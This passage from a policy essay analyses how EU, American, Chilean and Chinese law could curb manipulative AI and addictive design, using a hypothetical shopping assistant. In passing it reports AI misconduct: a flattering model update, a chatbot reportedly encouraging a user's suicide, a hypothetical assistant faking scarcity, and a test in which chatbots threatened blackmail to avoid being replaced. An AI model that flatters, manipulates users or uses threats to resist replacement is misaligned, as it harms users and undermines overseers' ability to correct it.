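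Cohen also objects that the draft treated certain groups as vulnerable to manipulation and everyone else as safe from it. The final Act added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques, which can cover hidden intent. The Commission now says that Article 5(1)(a) may also protect people outside the listed groups when a manipulative practice exploits their weaknesses. This answers much of her criticism. However, Article 5(1)(b) still applies only to certain groups, and the broader reading of Article 5(1)(a) depends on guidelines that a court could reject.

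In a deeper version of the criticism, Cohen wants legislators to stop picturing the potential victim as a rational and self-sufficient person. The Commission can reply that the Court of Justice softened this picture in 2024, when it accepted in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. But the AI Act still compares what people decided with what they would have decided without the technique. If years of recommendations have shaped someone's tastes, it is hard to say what they would have decided without them. The test therefore works much less well for long-standing influence than for a sudden, identifiable push.

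The Act's focus on decisions leaves another gap. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed extending the ban from changed behaviour to changed preferences. The Commission partly addresses this by including the formation of opinions and beliefs in its account of impaired decision-making. But under the Act's text, the ban applies only if people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A state-run chatbot that gradually changed what users believed, without leading them to do anything in particular, could therefore escape the ban. Rosenberg's 2026 wording would cover it because it expressly names beliefs and perspectives.

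In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) is more concerned with harm that builds slowly. A chatbot can mirror a user's low mood for weeks or years in conversations that each seem insignificant. He discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023 after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. The chatbot had reportedly reinforced his despair about the climate, and his widow believes he would be alive without it. Krook calls such patterns negative feedback loops, though in control theory they are positive feedback. A ban aimed at persuasive agents might miss these patterns.

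Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but he doubts it will prevent this kind. He also argues that labels are a weak defence, because users can become attached to a chatbot they know is artificial, and some evidence suggests that labels increase their trust. The Commission's companion-app example answers his doubts in principle. Eliza's reported replies, some of which encouraged the man to die, would also count as serious under the guidelines. A gentler chatbot that agreed with a depressed user for a year and never mentioned death would be a much harder case. Its provider could call the mirroring incidental and attribute the decline to events in the user's life. Article 5 allows a regulator to bring that case but gives it little help in proving it.

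Most recently, Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that the word "purposefully" brings the criminal law's idea of a guilty mind into a statistical process. They also object to "deploys" because it presents the system as a strategist choosing its methods. In their view, this wording leads regulators to ask what the system intended, when they should ask what patterns of output a particular set-up produced and who configured it. They would replace the phrase with "output-effect analysis".

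The Act is less exposed to this than the word "purposefully" suggests. A technique's effect is enough to meet the third condition, and Lasser-Chere and colleagues themselves note that providers and deployers need not intend significant harm. The Commission also reads the word as describing how a technique is designed or what it objectively aims at, so an inspector can look for evidence in instructions and training targets rather than for a machine's intentions.

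But the word "purposefully" must still exclude some behaviour, and the Commission's exception for incidental behaviour leaves the boundary unclear. For example, OpenAI did not intend its GPT-4o update to flatter users, which suggests that the flattery was incidental, but a court could reasonably call it purposeful because the training had rewarded it. If it did, OpenAI's precautions would still matter when the court decided whether significant harm was foreseeable.

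## The case for banning named design features: dark patterns and addictive design

A law can also ban specific design features. An inspector who suspects that an online shop's countdown timer is fake can load the page twice and see whether the clock restarts. She doesn't need to know what the shop intended or whether any customer lost money. Under the AI Act's manipulation ban, she would have to show that the timer impaired people's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm.

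Supporters of lists also argue that general prohibitions have worked poorly. EU consumer law has prohibited unfair commercial practices in general terms since 2005. Yet a study that the Commission published in 2022 found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers, according to a press release from the European consumer organisation BEUC, *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital-rights group EDRi, accepts that existing law often prohibits such designs already, but argues that regulators have achieved little because they must establish unfairness through complex legal assessments.

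Lists of banned practices also need enforcement. The 2005 directive's blacklist forbids shops from rushing customers by falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. Yet in a survey the Commission published in January 2023, consumer authorities found fake countdown timers on 42 of the 399 online shops they checked.

Feedback loops are harder to regulate with a list, because a list only covers tactics that somebody has already noticed. Suppose the law bans false claims of shortage, and the company behind the shopping assistant filters them out. The next round of retraining on completed sales will favour whatever works second best, perhaps a remark that customers who hesitated tended to regret it, without anyone at the company having to look for a way around the ban.

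In *Digital Fairness Act*, a summary of their policy brief, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative and addictive patterns to the incentives of businesses whose revenue depends on engagement. If they are right, banning one pattern leaves companies with the same reason to develop another. Albert and colleagues still want a blacklist, but as part of a law that covers the full range of unfair digital practices. European legislators have similarly combined lists with general bans.

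### Deceptive interfaces under the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the DSA is a general ban. It forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It requires no proof of intent or significant harm. It also lets the Commission issue guidelines on particular practices, such as making one option more prominent, asking users again to make a choice they have already made, or making a service harder to leave than to join.

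Its scope is much narrower than this wording suggests, because it covers only online platforms. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores content for its users and spreads it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. A shop that sells only its own goods is not a platform, and a chatbot that answers one person in private is hard to fit into the definition. Most small companies are also exempt.

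The article also excludes practices that fall under the 2005 consumer directive or the EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR. Consumer law generally covers tricking people into a purchase, and the GDPR covers tricking them into handing over personal data. These are two of the main purposes of dark patterns. The ban can still apply to other practices, such as a social network hiding the button for reporting illegal posts.

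Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing EU law already addresses the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Where a chatbot is selling something, there is little support for that argument in Article 25 but more in the consumer directive.

### Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to its opening memorandum, it would keep the old rules on misleading and aggressive practices, including the existing blacklist. A new chapter on digital fairness would add more specific duties.

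Article 10(1) would prohibit traders from running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which quotes the provision, points out that it would bind every trader with an online interface, whatever the business model. That would close the gap the DSA leaves for shops and chatbots. Because the design need only be "likely" to deceive, a regulator would not have to find a customer who was actually deceived.

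Ten practices would be unlawful in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal's examples are fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) adds false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) lists free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions.

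Some of these design features are easier to check than others. Anyone can see a pre-ticked box, but an inspector needs the warehouse records to tell whether a stock claim is false, and she has to use her judgement to decide when refusing has become too complicated. But none of these checks requires a theory of how the customer's mind works.

Article 10(3) would let the Commission add practices to the list, or modify those already on it, through a delegated act. A delegated act changes details of a law and stands unless Parliament or the member states' governments object. Under the 2005 directive, only the legislature could change the blacklist. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts disputes over this power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new outright ban might count as one.

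In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, not only digital practices as proposed. Using this power would be faster than passing a new law, but still slow compared with an assistant that learns from its sales every few weeks, because officials must notice a tactic, describe it and leave time for objections. The general ban in Article 10(1) would therefore have to deal with most new tactics, and the regulator would again have to argue about whether they are manipulative.

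The Commission left out a rule that would have addressed the feedback loop more directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 of the proposal bars advertising based on profiling only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the trader uses sensitive data such as health or religion. A platform that had learned which adults buy more when they are tired could still use that knowledge under Article 12, though Article 10 might stop it.

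### Article 17 and the off switch

Article 17, on addictive design, would require services to let users disable features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably foresee would do so, according to Stanciuc. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (counts of consecutive days of use that reset to zero after a missed day) and certain interactions with AI. She gives the standard as "compulsive or excessive use".

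The words "reasonably foreseen" matter for loops that nobody designed to be addictive. If training on user ratings produces a chatbot that people can't stop using, the company could not defend itself by saying it only wanted satisfied customers. It could still dispute what was foreseeable before release, but that would be harder once it had a few months of usage records.

*欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the draft, describes the AI interactions in question as those in which a system simulates a human relationship to encourage people to keep talking. Users would have the right to turn such functions off. This would be harder to do for a companion chatbot than for autoplay, because a chatbot has no separate component for warmth. Its maker would have to write new instructions or train a second version, and an inspector would then have to decide whether the result still simulated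 a relationship. The answer could be unclear if, for example, the chatbot remembered a user's birthday and asked how the party went.

Consumer law normally protects decisions about buying, so it fits a free video feed poorly. Article 3 of the proposal addresses this by treating continued use of a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony and colleagues note. A feature that keeps someone watching can then be unfair even if nobody sells anything. This extends consumer law substantially, and it suits feedback loops well because time spent is one of the most common things they optimize for.

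The Commission could add more features later, as with the blacklist. The wording is vague, and ITIF (2026), an industry-friendly think tank, objects, among other things, that it might cover any engaging medium, including books.

### Why the features would stay on by default

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* reports that in early 2025 the Commission was considering a stricter rule, which would disable such features by default. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that the impact assessment rejected turning them off by default for everyone, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience.

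Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, gave a more sympathetic reason. She accepted that addictive design can harm adults too, but said many of them like these features, such as streaks for exercising or learning a language. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports her answer in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, along with her promise that the off switch would have to be "very visible".

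In the Commission's public consultation, 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Domínguez de Olazábal cites a figure of 58% in favour of letting consumers opt into addictive features, but this covers only respondents who already supported EU action on addictive design, so the share among all respondents was probably lower. People choose whether to answer a consultation, which makes it a poor guide to what the public wants. The 58% figure does show that most supporters of regulation wanted more than an off switch.

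EDRi's criticism goes beyond the default. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that enjoying a service is little evidence that people want companies to keep testing how to hold them online longer than they intended. She also objects that the law would leave people to protect themselves against practices that companies deliberately design, test and profit from. In her view, if the EU can ban some manipulative designs, it has little reason to treat addictive ones so differently. Relying on users to protect themselves also has a practical problem, because a person who uses a feature compulsively may be the least likely to turn it off.

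Several members of the European Parliament agree with her. The Social Democrat Katarina Barley wants the features off by default. Ströbele Romero reports that the Green negotiator Kim van Sparrentak fears a new "stupid cookie banner" that would make users accept or refuse addictive features whenever they open a website or an app.

However, the comparison with cookie banners doesn't clearly favour an off-by-default rule. Companies show everyone those banners because they must get consent before tracking. If addictive features were off by default, companies would have the same reason to ask every user to turn them on. The blacklist's ban on repeated requests would help, but one well-designed request might be enough to persuade users. An off-by-default rule would have to limit how companies may ask, or require users to look for the setting themselves.

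The estimates of costs and benefits depend on a similar disputed judgment about what people want. The impact assessment puts the benefit of the proposed measures at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of time lost. The estimated cost to businesses is €678 million a year. Someone who considers time spent watching autoplay worthwhile would count less of it as lost, and so would estimate a smaller benefit.

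### Getting around the off switch

According to Sibony and colleagues' summary, Article 29 would prohibit any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital-fairness chapter. A video app that provided the switch but hid it seven menus deep would break this rule. A companion chatbot that pleaded with its user not to use the switch would probably break it too.

The outcome is less clear when a company replaces a forbidden feature with a close substitute. Suppose a user turns off endless scrolling and the app instead shows ten videos at a time, followed by a large button that most people tap without thinking. The company could say it had complied. A regulator could reply that the button served to defeat the user's choice, and would probably want the company's test results to prove it. Article 29 also protects only the duties in that chapter, so a new persuasive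 tactic that breaches none of them isn't circumvention.

Domínguez de Olazábal argues that some features covered by Article 17 might also be unlawful under Article 10, or under the general ban on unfair practices, even if users can turn them off. She says the text needs to make this explicit, because companies could otherwise defend manipulation by pointing to the off switch.

Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken their positions on the DFA. Its rules would apply twelve months after it enters into force.

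### Children under the KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, a law on children's safety online, in September 2026. The KIDS Act and the DFA are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026).

According to Ströbele Romero, the DFA would let adults turn off endless scrolling, autoplay and streaks, whereas the KIDS Act would ban such features for children. A language app would therefore have to remove streaks for a thirteen-year-old, but her father could choose to keep his.

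For children, the ban removes the problem of defaults and most of the argument about consent, but the company then has to know which users are children. EDRi wants practices that harm everyone to be unlawful for everyone, partly because rules that cover only minors lead to more age checks.

### American laws on dark patterns and feeds

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a user interface designed or manipulated with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". Under the state's privacy regulations, the company's intent is a factor but isn't decisive. The definition could describe a persuasive chatbot. But the law is about personal data, and the definition's main consequence is that agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. This limits how a company may get permission to use someone's data, but doesn't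 restrict its sales methods.

Two 2024 laws, one in New York and one in California, come closer to regulating a feedback loop. Broadly, they bar platforms from providing "addictive feeds" to minors without a parent's consent. Both definitions cover services that recommend, select or prioritise media from other users based on information associated with the user or the user's device. Neither definition requires proof that a feed is addictive.

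Much of the law's scope depends on its exceptions. A platform may use information that it does not persistently associate with the user or device, as long as the information does not concern the user's earlier interactions with other people's media. It may show posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow, and it may respond to a search if it doesn't keep the search terms linked to the person. If a fourteen-year-old watches three diet videos to the end, the platform may not use that information to choose a fourth.

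In control terms, these laws disconnect the sensor from the controller. They stop the fast loop as well as the medium one, because lingering over a video is an interaction even if the platform deletes the record an hour later. They mostly leave the slow loop intact. A platform can still show every teenager in the state the clips that held the most viewers last week, because that ranking uses no information about the individual teenager.

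Under this approach, a regulator needs to know which data went into the ranking, but doesn't have to prove what the feed was for or whether it hurt anyone. The drawback is that the rule applies regardless of whose goal the loop serves. A feed that learned which explanations of fractions a pupil understood would also need parental consent if other users had made the videos.

The laws also cover only media that users generate or share. A chatbot writes its own replies, so it can adapt to each message a teenager sends without meeting the definition of an addictive feed. Removing the limit to user-generated or shared media could bring chatbots under the definition, but it could also bar them from using a user's previous messages, which they need to hold a conversation.

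California's law currently applies only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From 1 January 2027, a platform must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before providing such a feed without parental consent. The trade association NetChoice has challenged the law in court. New York's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the state's law takes effect 180 days after she issues the final version.

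### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Adapting to the user is thus part of the law's definition of a companion chatbot, and the law doesn't prohibit it.

Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. They also need a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind that user at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. An inspector can check this by timing the reminders.

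An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. It would have been one of the few rules anywhere aimed at the objective of a conversational loop, but it might have been hard to distinguish encouragement to keep chatting from an interesting reply.

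China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services for comment in December 2025. The draft forbids providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. It also bars them from using algorithmic manipulation or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. These provisions are closer to the general bans than to a list of named features, and they have the same weakness, since few companies would state in a design document that they aim to induce addiction.

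Other parts of the Chinese draft are more concrete. A service would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and an emotional companion would have to let people leave without obstruction. Providers would also need separate consent before training their models on users' conversations. This consent rule is unusual in that it affects the slow loop, by restricting the data a company would need to learn which replies keep users talking. A company could still train on the conversations of users who agreed.

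The draft also requires a feedback loop. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and intervene when they found extreme distress or addiction. Rosenberg's proposal to bar platforms from tracking emotions for persuasive purposes could forbid this, at least if the intervention tried to persuade the user to log off or call for help. The Chinese regulator evidently thinks companions can't be made safe without some of the sensing that also makes them risky.

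### The shopping assistant and its pitches

Most of these laws would not cover the shopping assistant. It is not an online platform under the DSA, it shows no feed of other users' posts, and California's companion-chatbot law exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. The definition of dark patterns in California's privacy law would matter only if the assistant tricked the customer into letting the platform keep the assistant's notes. The DFA would be more useful if a court accepted the assistant's replies as part of an online interface.

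| What the assistant does | Likely result under the proposed DFA |
|---|---|
| Claims falsely that only two vacuum cleaners are left | Unlawful under the blacklist |
| Hides the manufacturer's payment | Probably unlawful under the rules on misleading practices carried over from 2005 |
| Switches from suction to $28 a year | Not one of the known blacklisted practices; unlawful only if likely to manipulate or distort her choice |
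| Keeps a note that guarantees persuade her | Article 12 permits it, since the note contains no sensitive data |
| Acts like a friend so that she keeps chatting | Article 17 may require an off switch |

The blacklist's strength is that it applies regardless of the amount lost or the company's intent. It therefore covers the false shortage, even though the customer's $80 loss was too small for Article 5 of the AI Act.

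The Act would blacklist repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions. This could also cover the fast loop while it is running, because a persuasive loop is built to try again. In the original conversation, the customer said only that the vacuum cleaner cost more than she had in mind. That sounds like hesitation, so a court would probably allow the assistant one new argument. Suppose instead she had answered, "No, please show me something for $200," and the assistant had responded with the guarantee, then a payment plan, then a story about a neighbour's cheap machine. Although the messages differ, all three would be attempts to reverse her decision.

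Whether the ban applied would depend on how the final text describes the repetition. If it covers only identical pop-ups, the assistant could avoid it by varying its wording, as language models do anyway. If it covers any further attempt to sell a product the customer has turned down, it would stop a persuasive loop at the first clear refusal. An inspector could check for that by reading the transcript, without access to the model, but the ban would not protect a customer who never clearly refuses.

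## The case for banning techniques and sensors: subliminal advertising and neuromarketing

A feedback loop around a user needs a way to influence the person and a way to measure the reaction. If a law removes either one, the loop can't close, whatever its operator intends. An inspector can enforce such a law by looking for a hidden image in a broadcast or a brain sensor in a headset, without having to decide what counts as manipulation.

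The oldest laws against specific techniques or sensors ban subliminal advertising, which uses messages too brief or too faint for people to notice. Newer ones restrict the measurement of brain activity and emotions. The subliminal bans provide decades of experience with forbidding a technique, but the advertising they target was open-loop. A cinema projector flashed the same words at the whole audience and did not measure or adapt to their reactions.

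### Popcorn and Coca-Cola

In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that he had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto a cinema screen for a three-thousandth of a second every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. He said popcorn sales rose by 57% and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. Time reported that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, had assured an outraged congressman that the agency was investigating whether anyone already used the technique on television. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957), Vicary did not fear regulation, as long as it was reasonable and let everyone know "the rules of the road".

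His experiment had no control group, and other researchers failed to reproduce the results. Discover's *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* recounts that in 1962 he conceded he had collected too little data to be meaningful. According to *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, a psychology paper on subliminal advertising, he admitted making the data up. *Subliminal Priming*, a 2018 research review, still gives the sales increases as the results of his experiment.

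American broadcasters revised their own codes in 1958 to ban subliminal messages. Harry Schiller's *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law-review article from 1982–83, notes that the codes had no enforcement mechanism and that two bills to ban the technique died in a House committee. The FCC at first only advised caution. At Christmas 1973, several television stations carried an advertisement for a children's game called Husker-Du with the words "Get it" hidden in it. In January 1974 the agency declared the technique contrary to the public interest, writing that "whether effective or not, such broadcasts clearly are intended to be deceptive."

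An advertiser therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that the hidden words had sold nothing, and the FCC inferred the intent to deceive from the technique itself. But Schiller notes that the FCC's statement lacks the authority of a rule. More than fifty years later, federal regulations still only refer broadcasters to it, according to FindLaw's *Subliminal perception*.

The European Union's 1989 television directive imposed a binding ban on subliminal techniques in advertising, and Article 9 of the current Audiovisual Media Services Directive keeps it. Since 2018 the ban has also covered advertising on video-sharing platforms. Cohen describes it as strict liability, because using the technique is enough to break the rule. Under the AI Act, a regulator who finds "subliminal techniques" must also apply tests for distorted behaviour and significant harm.

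### Looking for hidden messages

An inspector can find a single-frame image by playing the recording slowly. Schiller worried about a newer method, which laid a faint image over the whole film so that slow playback could not isolate it. Hidden sounds were easier to find than these faint images, because an engineer could amplify them. The images are probably easier to find now that software can compare every pixel of a digital recording.

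Cohen notes a problem with any such inspection, which is that a message arguably stops being subliminal once a viewer consciously detects it. Slow playback mostly avoids this problem, because the audience at home watches at normal speed. Her examples of visible but unnoticed messages are harder to regulate. A KFC commercial contained a picture of a dollar bill in the lettuce of a chicken burger, and a budget airline pre-selected paid seats while mentioning the free alternative in small print. Anyone who looked in the right place could see the dollar bill or the free option. A ban on techniques is easy to enforce against a hidden frame, but applying it to these examples raises the same arguments about attention and deception as a general ban on manipulation.

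Very few cases followed. When Schiller telephoned the FCC in September 1981, he learned that it had caught nobody, had no decisions to show him and knew of no pending court cases. His article otherwise treats subliminal persuasion as powerful and ubiquitous, so he had no reason to play down the number of offenders. At a government hearing that month, Charles Adams of the American Association of Advertising Agencies argued that the advertiser, the agency, the production house and the station would all have to keep a hidden advertisement secret, but he admitted that, as far as he knew, nobody in the industry was checking.

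The best-known later complaint concerned a Republican television advertisement from the 2000 election campaign that briefly showed the letters "RATS", a fragment of the word "bureaucrats". The Ashbrook Center's *Of RATS and Men* recounts that Senators Ron Wyden and John Breaux asked the FCC for an "immediate and impartial review". The FCC replied in a letter, *Honorable Ron Wyden and Honorable John B. Breaux*, and imposed no penalty. A few years later, viewers spotted a McDonald's slogan and a hamburger in a single frame of an American cooking show. The channel called this a technical error.

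This record could mean that advertisers obeyed the bans or that regulators didn't look. Advertisers may also have had little reason to break them.

### How well subliminal advertising works

Charles Trappey tested whether subliminal advertising changes what people choose. Trappey (1996), in *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, combined 23 results from nine articles, in which people chose between products such as brands of rice, perfume and chocolate. He had to leave out Vicary's study because it lacked the statistics needed to calculate an effect. Only three of the 23 results gave statistically significant support for subliminal advertising. The combined correlation was

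r = 0.0585, so r² ≈ 0.0034

Whether people had seen a hidden message accounted for about a third of one percent of the variation in their choices. Trappey concludes that there is very little effect and notes that the correlation is in the same range as the one between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack. Doctors have found aspirin useful because a small effect can matter when very many people take it. Television also reaches very many people, but most of these experiments took place in laboratories, where participants have fewer distractions than at home.

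Some later experiments found effects under narrow conditions. Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of the drink Lipton Ice at participants, who then chose it more often, but only if they were thirsty. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* cites this result and warns that it is hard to prove in such studies that participants did not see the message. Researchers at the University of Washington had already produced a repeatable effect of subliminal messages, announced in UW News' *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996). However, that effect was on how people processed words in a laboratory, which does not show that subliminal messages can sell a drink.

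*The evasive truth* reports an experiment on whether briefly showing people part of a statement makes the whole statement seem truer. It found no reliable effect, either when the text was subliminal or when participants could see it. Earlier studies had found an effect with visible text, so the experiment provides little evidence about subliminal messages in particular.

The research suggests that advertisers who obeyed the ban on subliminal advertising gave up very little, but companies barred from using persuasive chatbots might give up more. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books nearly tripled the share of readers who chose one. A company with such a chatbot has a much stronger reason to look for ways around a ban, so the uneventful history of subliminal advertising is a poor guide to how well companies would comply.

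### Brain scans and headsets

Neuromarketing measures the brain and body to find out how people respond to products and advertisements. Its methods range from brain scanners to sensors that detect slight changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. *Analysis of physiological and non-contact signals to evaluate the emotional component* describes an experiment in which participants tasted Coca-Cola and a similar drink, first without knowing the brands and then knowing them. Their skin responses reflected the brand, but the researchers learned just by asking that 44% had changed their preference between the two rounds.

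Used this way, neuromarketing is a slow loop. A company measures some volunteers, rewrites the advertisement and shows the new version to everyone. A headset or smart glasses could make the loop fast by measuring each customer during the sale.

France bans neuromarketing that uses brain imaging, the most intrusive kind. Since 2011, Article 16-14 of its Civil Code has allowed brain imaging only for medicine, scientific research and expert evidence in court. In 2021, legislators removed functional brain imaging, which shows the brain at work, from the court exception. The person scanned must consent in writing, but consent doesn't make a scan for advertising legal, because marketing is not a permitted purpose. The rule is easy to enforce for MRI scanners, because they fill a room and are mostly found in hospitals and laboratories.

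It is less clear whether "brain imaging" includes electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and needs only a light headset. Eye trackers and skin sensors seem to fall outside the rule. French law also permits brain imaging for scientific research, and an agency can read the published results and design its advertisements accordingly.

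Chile chose broader wording in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment, then bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that he could not export his own recordings without a paid licence and that Emotiv kept them in its cloud. The company replied that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research.

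On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It held that using his data for research required his specific consent, ordered Emotiv to delete the data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. Girardi did not have to show that anyone had used the recordings to influence him, so the ruling shows how little a ban on a sensor or its data can require a claimant to prove. But the case concerned storage and consent, and no court has yet decided what the Chilean amendment means for a headset whose owner agrees to let a shop read its data.

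### Neural data in American states

Several American states have added data from the nervous system to their privacy laws. As Skladany notes, Colorado requires explicit consent to use a person's neural data. California's law, in force since January 2025, gives consumers a right to limit some uses of it. Montana followed in October 2025 and Connecticut in July 2026. UNESCO adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025.

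The state definitions differ in ways that matter to a company building a persuasive loop:

- Colorado's covers only data that a company uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. A headset maker that adapts its sales pitch to an anonymous customer's brain signals might escape it.
- California's includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, but excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information.
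- Montana's leaves out the downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as breathing rate and the widening of the pupils.
- Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system, so a skin sensor would probably fall outside it.

The Montana exclusion covers pupil size, one of the signals Rosenberg expects persuasive agents to use. The exclusion still makes sense as drafting, because nearly everything people do, including typing, is an effect of neural activity, and a law without some exclusion would treat every keystroke as brain data.

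These are also privacy laws, and they mostly let a company proceed if the user agrees. Someone who buys a headset to play games may well tap "accept" on the terms. France's list of permitted purposes is stricter because it excludes marketing even if the user consents.

### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has forbidden AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is for medical or safety purposes. A regulator doesn't have to show that the employer wanted to manipulate anyone or that a worker suffered harm.

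In the preamble, legislators give two reasons for the ban. They doubt that AI can read emotions reliably, since people express them differently across cultures and situations, and they note that workers and pupils have less power than the institutions that watch them. The first reason would matter less in sales. A sales system can use a raised eyebrow whether it means surprise or doubt, as long as customers who raise an eyebrow are more likely to buy after hearing about the guarantee.

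The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour. This includes facial expressions, voice and typing rhythm, but not the words someone types. An employer's software could therefore break the law by detecting anger in how hard and fast a worker types an email, but not by detecting it in the email's text.

The exceptions are narrow. A medical device that helps an autistic employee may be lawful, but the Commission does not count general monitoring of stress or burnout as a medical use. Pain and tiredness are not emotions under the Act, so a system that warns a pilot of fatigue needs no exception.

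The Act protects customers much less than employees. A call centre may not use AI to track its employees' emotions through their voices, but the Commission says the ban does not stop it from tracking callers' emotions. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act requires whoever uses emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. Rosenberg, in *Worried About AI?*, would go further and stop AI systems from using emotional reactions to persuade anyone.

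### Keeping psychology out of training data

Skladany instead wants lawmakers to keep behavioural economics and neuroscience out of AI training data, so that models don't learn about human weaknesses. He calls such limits "datarails". They would cover topics such as loss aversion (people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain), herd behaviour and anchoring (the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first number they see). He would allow exceptions for medical research, public health and education, but would keep the specialised education tools separate from other AI systems.

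His main argument is that developers can review training data before they use it, but can't foresee every harmful thing a chatbot might write or every trick that would get past its safeguards. He also expects this review to be cheaper than moderating social media, where hundreds of millions of people constantly upload new material. He suggests checking compliance by having companies document how they filtered the data and disclose a random sample. Governments could also try to extract forbidden knowledge from models, and could pay bounties to outside hackers who succeed.

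A random sample would be a weak check. Suppose one document in 100,000 explains anchoring. A training set of ten billion documents would contain about 100,000 such explanations, yet a random sample of 10,000 documents would miss all of them about 90% of the time:

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

Inspectors with access to the whole training set could search it for the word "anchoring". That would find the textbooks, but not an advertisement that reads "Was $400, now $280", which uses anchoring without naming it. Old advertisements, sales manuals and online product pages contain many such examples, and a model can learn the pattern from them even if no psychology journals are in its training set.

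Skladany concedes that AI might learn the same insights from how people communicate, but argues that this is no reason to give up. He treats such learning as a future possibility, though his opening example suggests it is closer than that. He describes a safety test in which chatbots discovered that an executive planned to replace them and threatened to reveal his extramarital affair. A model can learn about blackmail from novels and news reports, without any neuroscience.

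The proposal would also do little about a model that learns from its own customers. Even if every mention of loss aversion were removed from the shopping assistant's original data, retraining on completed sales could teach it that people respond to a threatened loss. To prevent that, a law would have to restrict the sales records used for retraining or the retraining objective.

Filtering also has a drawback for users. A customer could ask an ordinary chatbot why a countdown timer makes her feel rushed, and a model trained on psychologists' writing about such pressure could explain it and suggest that she wait a day. A model trained without that material might write the countdown just as well but be worse at warning her about it. Filtering seems better suited to dangerous technical knowledge found in a few specialised documents.

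### A webcam for the shopping assistant

Suppose the company behind the shopping assistant adds a webcam. The customer frowns when she sees the $280 price, and the assistant immediately brings up the guarantee. A law against reading customers' faces to persuade them would stop this. Article 5(1)(f) would not apply, because she is shopping at home and is neither an employee nor a pupil.

The company removes the webcam, and the assistant again relies on the user's typed remark about the price. That remark is better evidence than her frown, which might have been about the colour. The medium and slow loops can still run because they did not depend on the webcam.

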